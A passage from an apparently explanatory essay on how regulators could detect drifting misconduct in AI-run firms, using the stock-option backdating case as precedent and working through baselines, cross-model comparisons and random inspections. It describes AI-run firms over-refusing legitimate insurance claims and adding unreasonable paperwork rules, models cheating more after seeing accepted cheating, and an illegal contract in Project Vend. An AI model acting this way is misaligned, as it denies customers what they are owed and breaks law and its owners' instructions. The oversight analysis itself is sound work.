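The other case concerned stock options, which let executives buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. The lower the price on that day, the more the option is worth. Erik Lie, another finance scholar, studied nearly 6,000 grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. On average, share prices did unusually badly just before the grant date and unusually well just after. Part of this pattern came from movements in the whole market, which executives could hardly have predicted, though they may have known that good news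 about their own company was coming. In 2005 Lie suggested that some companies had chosen the grant date afterwards by looking back for a low price.

A single lucky date proves little, but if a month has 20 trading days, the chance of picking the month's lowest price five years in a row is about one in 3.2 million. Randall Heron and Lie also found that the pattern became much weaker after August 2002, when companies had to start reporting grants within two business days and so had little time to choose a date afterwards. Choosing a date afterwards could be legal, but many companies had hidden the practice from shareholders and left its cost out of their accounts. According to Ceresney, the SEC charged 29 companies and 76 former directors and senior officers, and obtained orders for more than $650 million.

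In both cases, the researchers had public data and an expectation that didn't depend on how other firms in the group behaved. They could also compare the suspicious data with prices on other exchanges or with grants under the new rule. But having the data was not enough to show what was happening. In 1997 David Yermack found that share prices tended to rise after option grants, and thought executives were arranging grants ahead of good news. Eight years later, Lie published the evidence that dates were being chosen afterwards.

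### Keeping the baseline fixed

A fixed baseline is the most direct remedy for the problem in the 500-firm example. It can also detect small shared drift, because the average of 500 firms varies much less than any one firm's figure. If the firms vary independently, chance typically moves their average by only about 0.09 percentage points (2 divided by the square root of 500), so even a rise of half a point would be conspicuous.

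However, refusal rates might not vary independently among firms that use similar models. Suppose they had a correlation of 0.40, which Begin and colleagues found between different models' errors. The average across 500 firms would then be only as precise as an average across 2.5 independent firms, and chance would typically move it by about 1.3 points. A rise of 6 points would still be distinguishable from chance, but a rise of half a point would not.

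With a fixed baseline, the regulator can't distinguish drift from honest change. If customers start to make more false claims, honest firms will refuse more of them, and the regulator could flag hundreds of honest firms. Updating the baseline regularly would reduce these false alarms but could hide slow drift. Suppose drift adds one percentage point to the refusal rate each year, and the regulator always compares firms with the average of the previous three years. After six years the firms refuse 16% of claims, but the baseline has risen to 14%, so a typical firm is only 1 standard deviation above it. Keeping the original baseline and recording the reason for every adjustment would be safer.

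The baseline also has to come from a period before the drift began. If the first AI-run firms already refuse too many claims, a baseline drawn from their data will make that refusal rate look normal. Data from companies run by people could serve instead, although those companies may also have refused too many claims.

### Looking for patterns that honest firms can't produce

A test like the one for odd eighths doesn't need a drift-free starting period. If the 500 firms trade with one another, each sale between them is also a purchase, so the totals should match. If they report $40 million of sales to one another but only $37 million of purchases, some may have invented $3 million of sales, or they may have recorded the same deals at different times. The test works even if all 500 firms invent sales, but it doesn't identify which firms to investigate, and it fails if the supposed buyers invent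 matching purchases.

It would also miss Halden's refused claims, because no rule of arithmetic determines how many claims a firm should refuse.

Some patterns that would suggest collusion between human managers might be innocent in AI-run firms. If ten companies run by people submit identical sealed bids for a contract, they have probably talked to one another. Ten AI-run firms that give the same model the same costs might arrive at the same bid without any contact. Investigators could check by giving the model those costs many times, each in a separate run. If its bids vary widely, the firms' identical bids need another explanation.

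### Comparing firms that use different models

If firms have to report which model they use, a regulator can compare groups of firms instead of individual ones. Suppose 200 of the 500 firms use a model that drifts and refuse 16% of claims on average, while the other 300 refuse 10%. Each drifting firm is only about 1 standard deviation above the overall average, but the gap between the two groups is 6 points. If firms vary independently, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 points. The wide range in Gray Swan's figures suggests that such gaps could be common.

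The gap wouldn't prove that the model was responsible, because firms choose their models. Struggling firms might choose a cheap model and also have more reason to refuse claims. The evidence would be stronger if firms began to refuse more claims soon after switching to that model, while similar firms that kept their old model did not.

Comparing AI-run firms with one another would miss drift that all models share, including drift caused by competition. It would also be less able to detect drift if misconduct spread between models. Vaid found that seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. If one model ran 490 of the 500 firms, the other ten would be a poor basis for comparison.

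### Opening firms at random

Random inspections, which can also correct biased training data, are most likely to find drift when it is common. These are the chances that 20 randomly chosen firms include at least one that is drifting:

| Drifting firms out of 500 | Chance that the sample includes one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 250 | more than 99.9% |

Peer comparison works best when a single firm drifts. It is less likely to reveal drift that many firms share, but even 20 inspections a year would catch much of that. Inspectors who read the full logs could also find misconduct that nobody had thought to measure, such as the illegal onion contract in Project Vend.

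But inspectors have to recognise drift. If they find the same unreasonable paperwork rules at every repair company, they may assume the rules are normal in the trade. They would need to judge each firm against its contracts, its owners' instructions and the law, not against the last firm they inspected. A regulator that uses AI to read the logs should also choose a different model from the one that runs the firm. The results of Begin and colleagues suggest this would reduce the overlap between the two models' mistakes but not remove it, so people would still have to read some of the logs.
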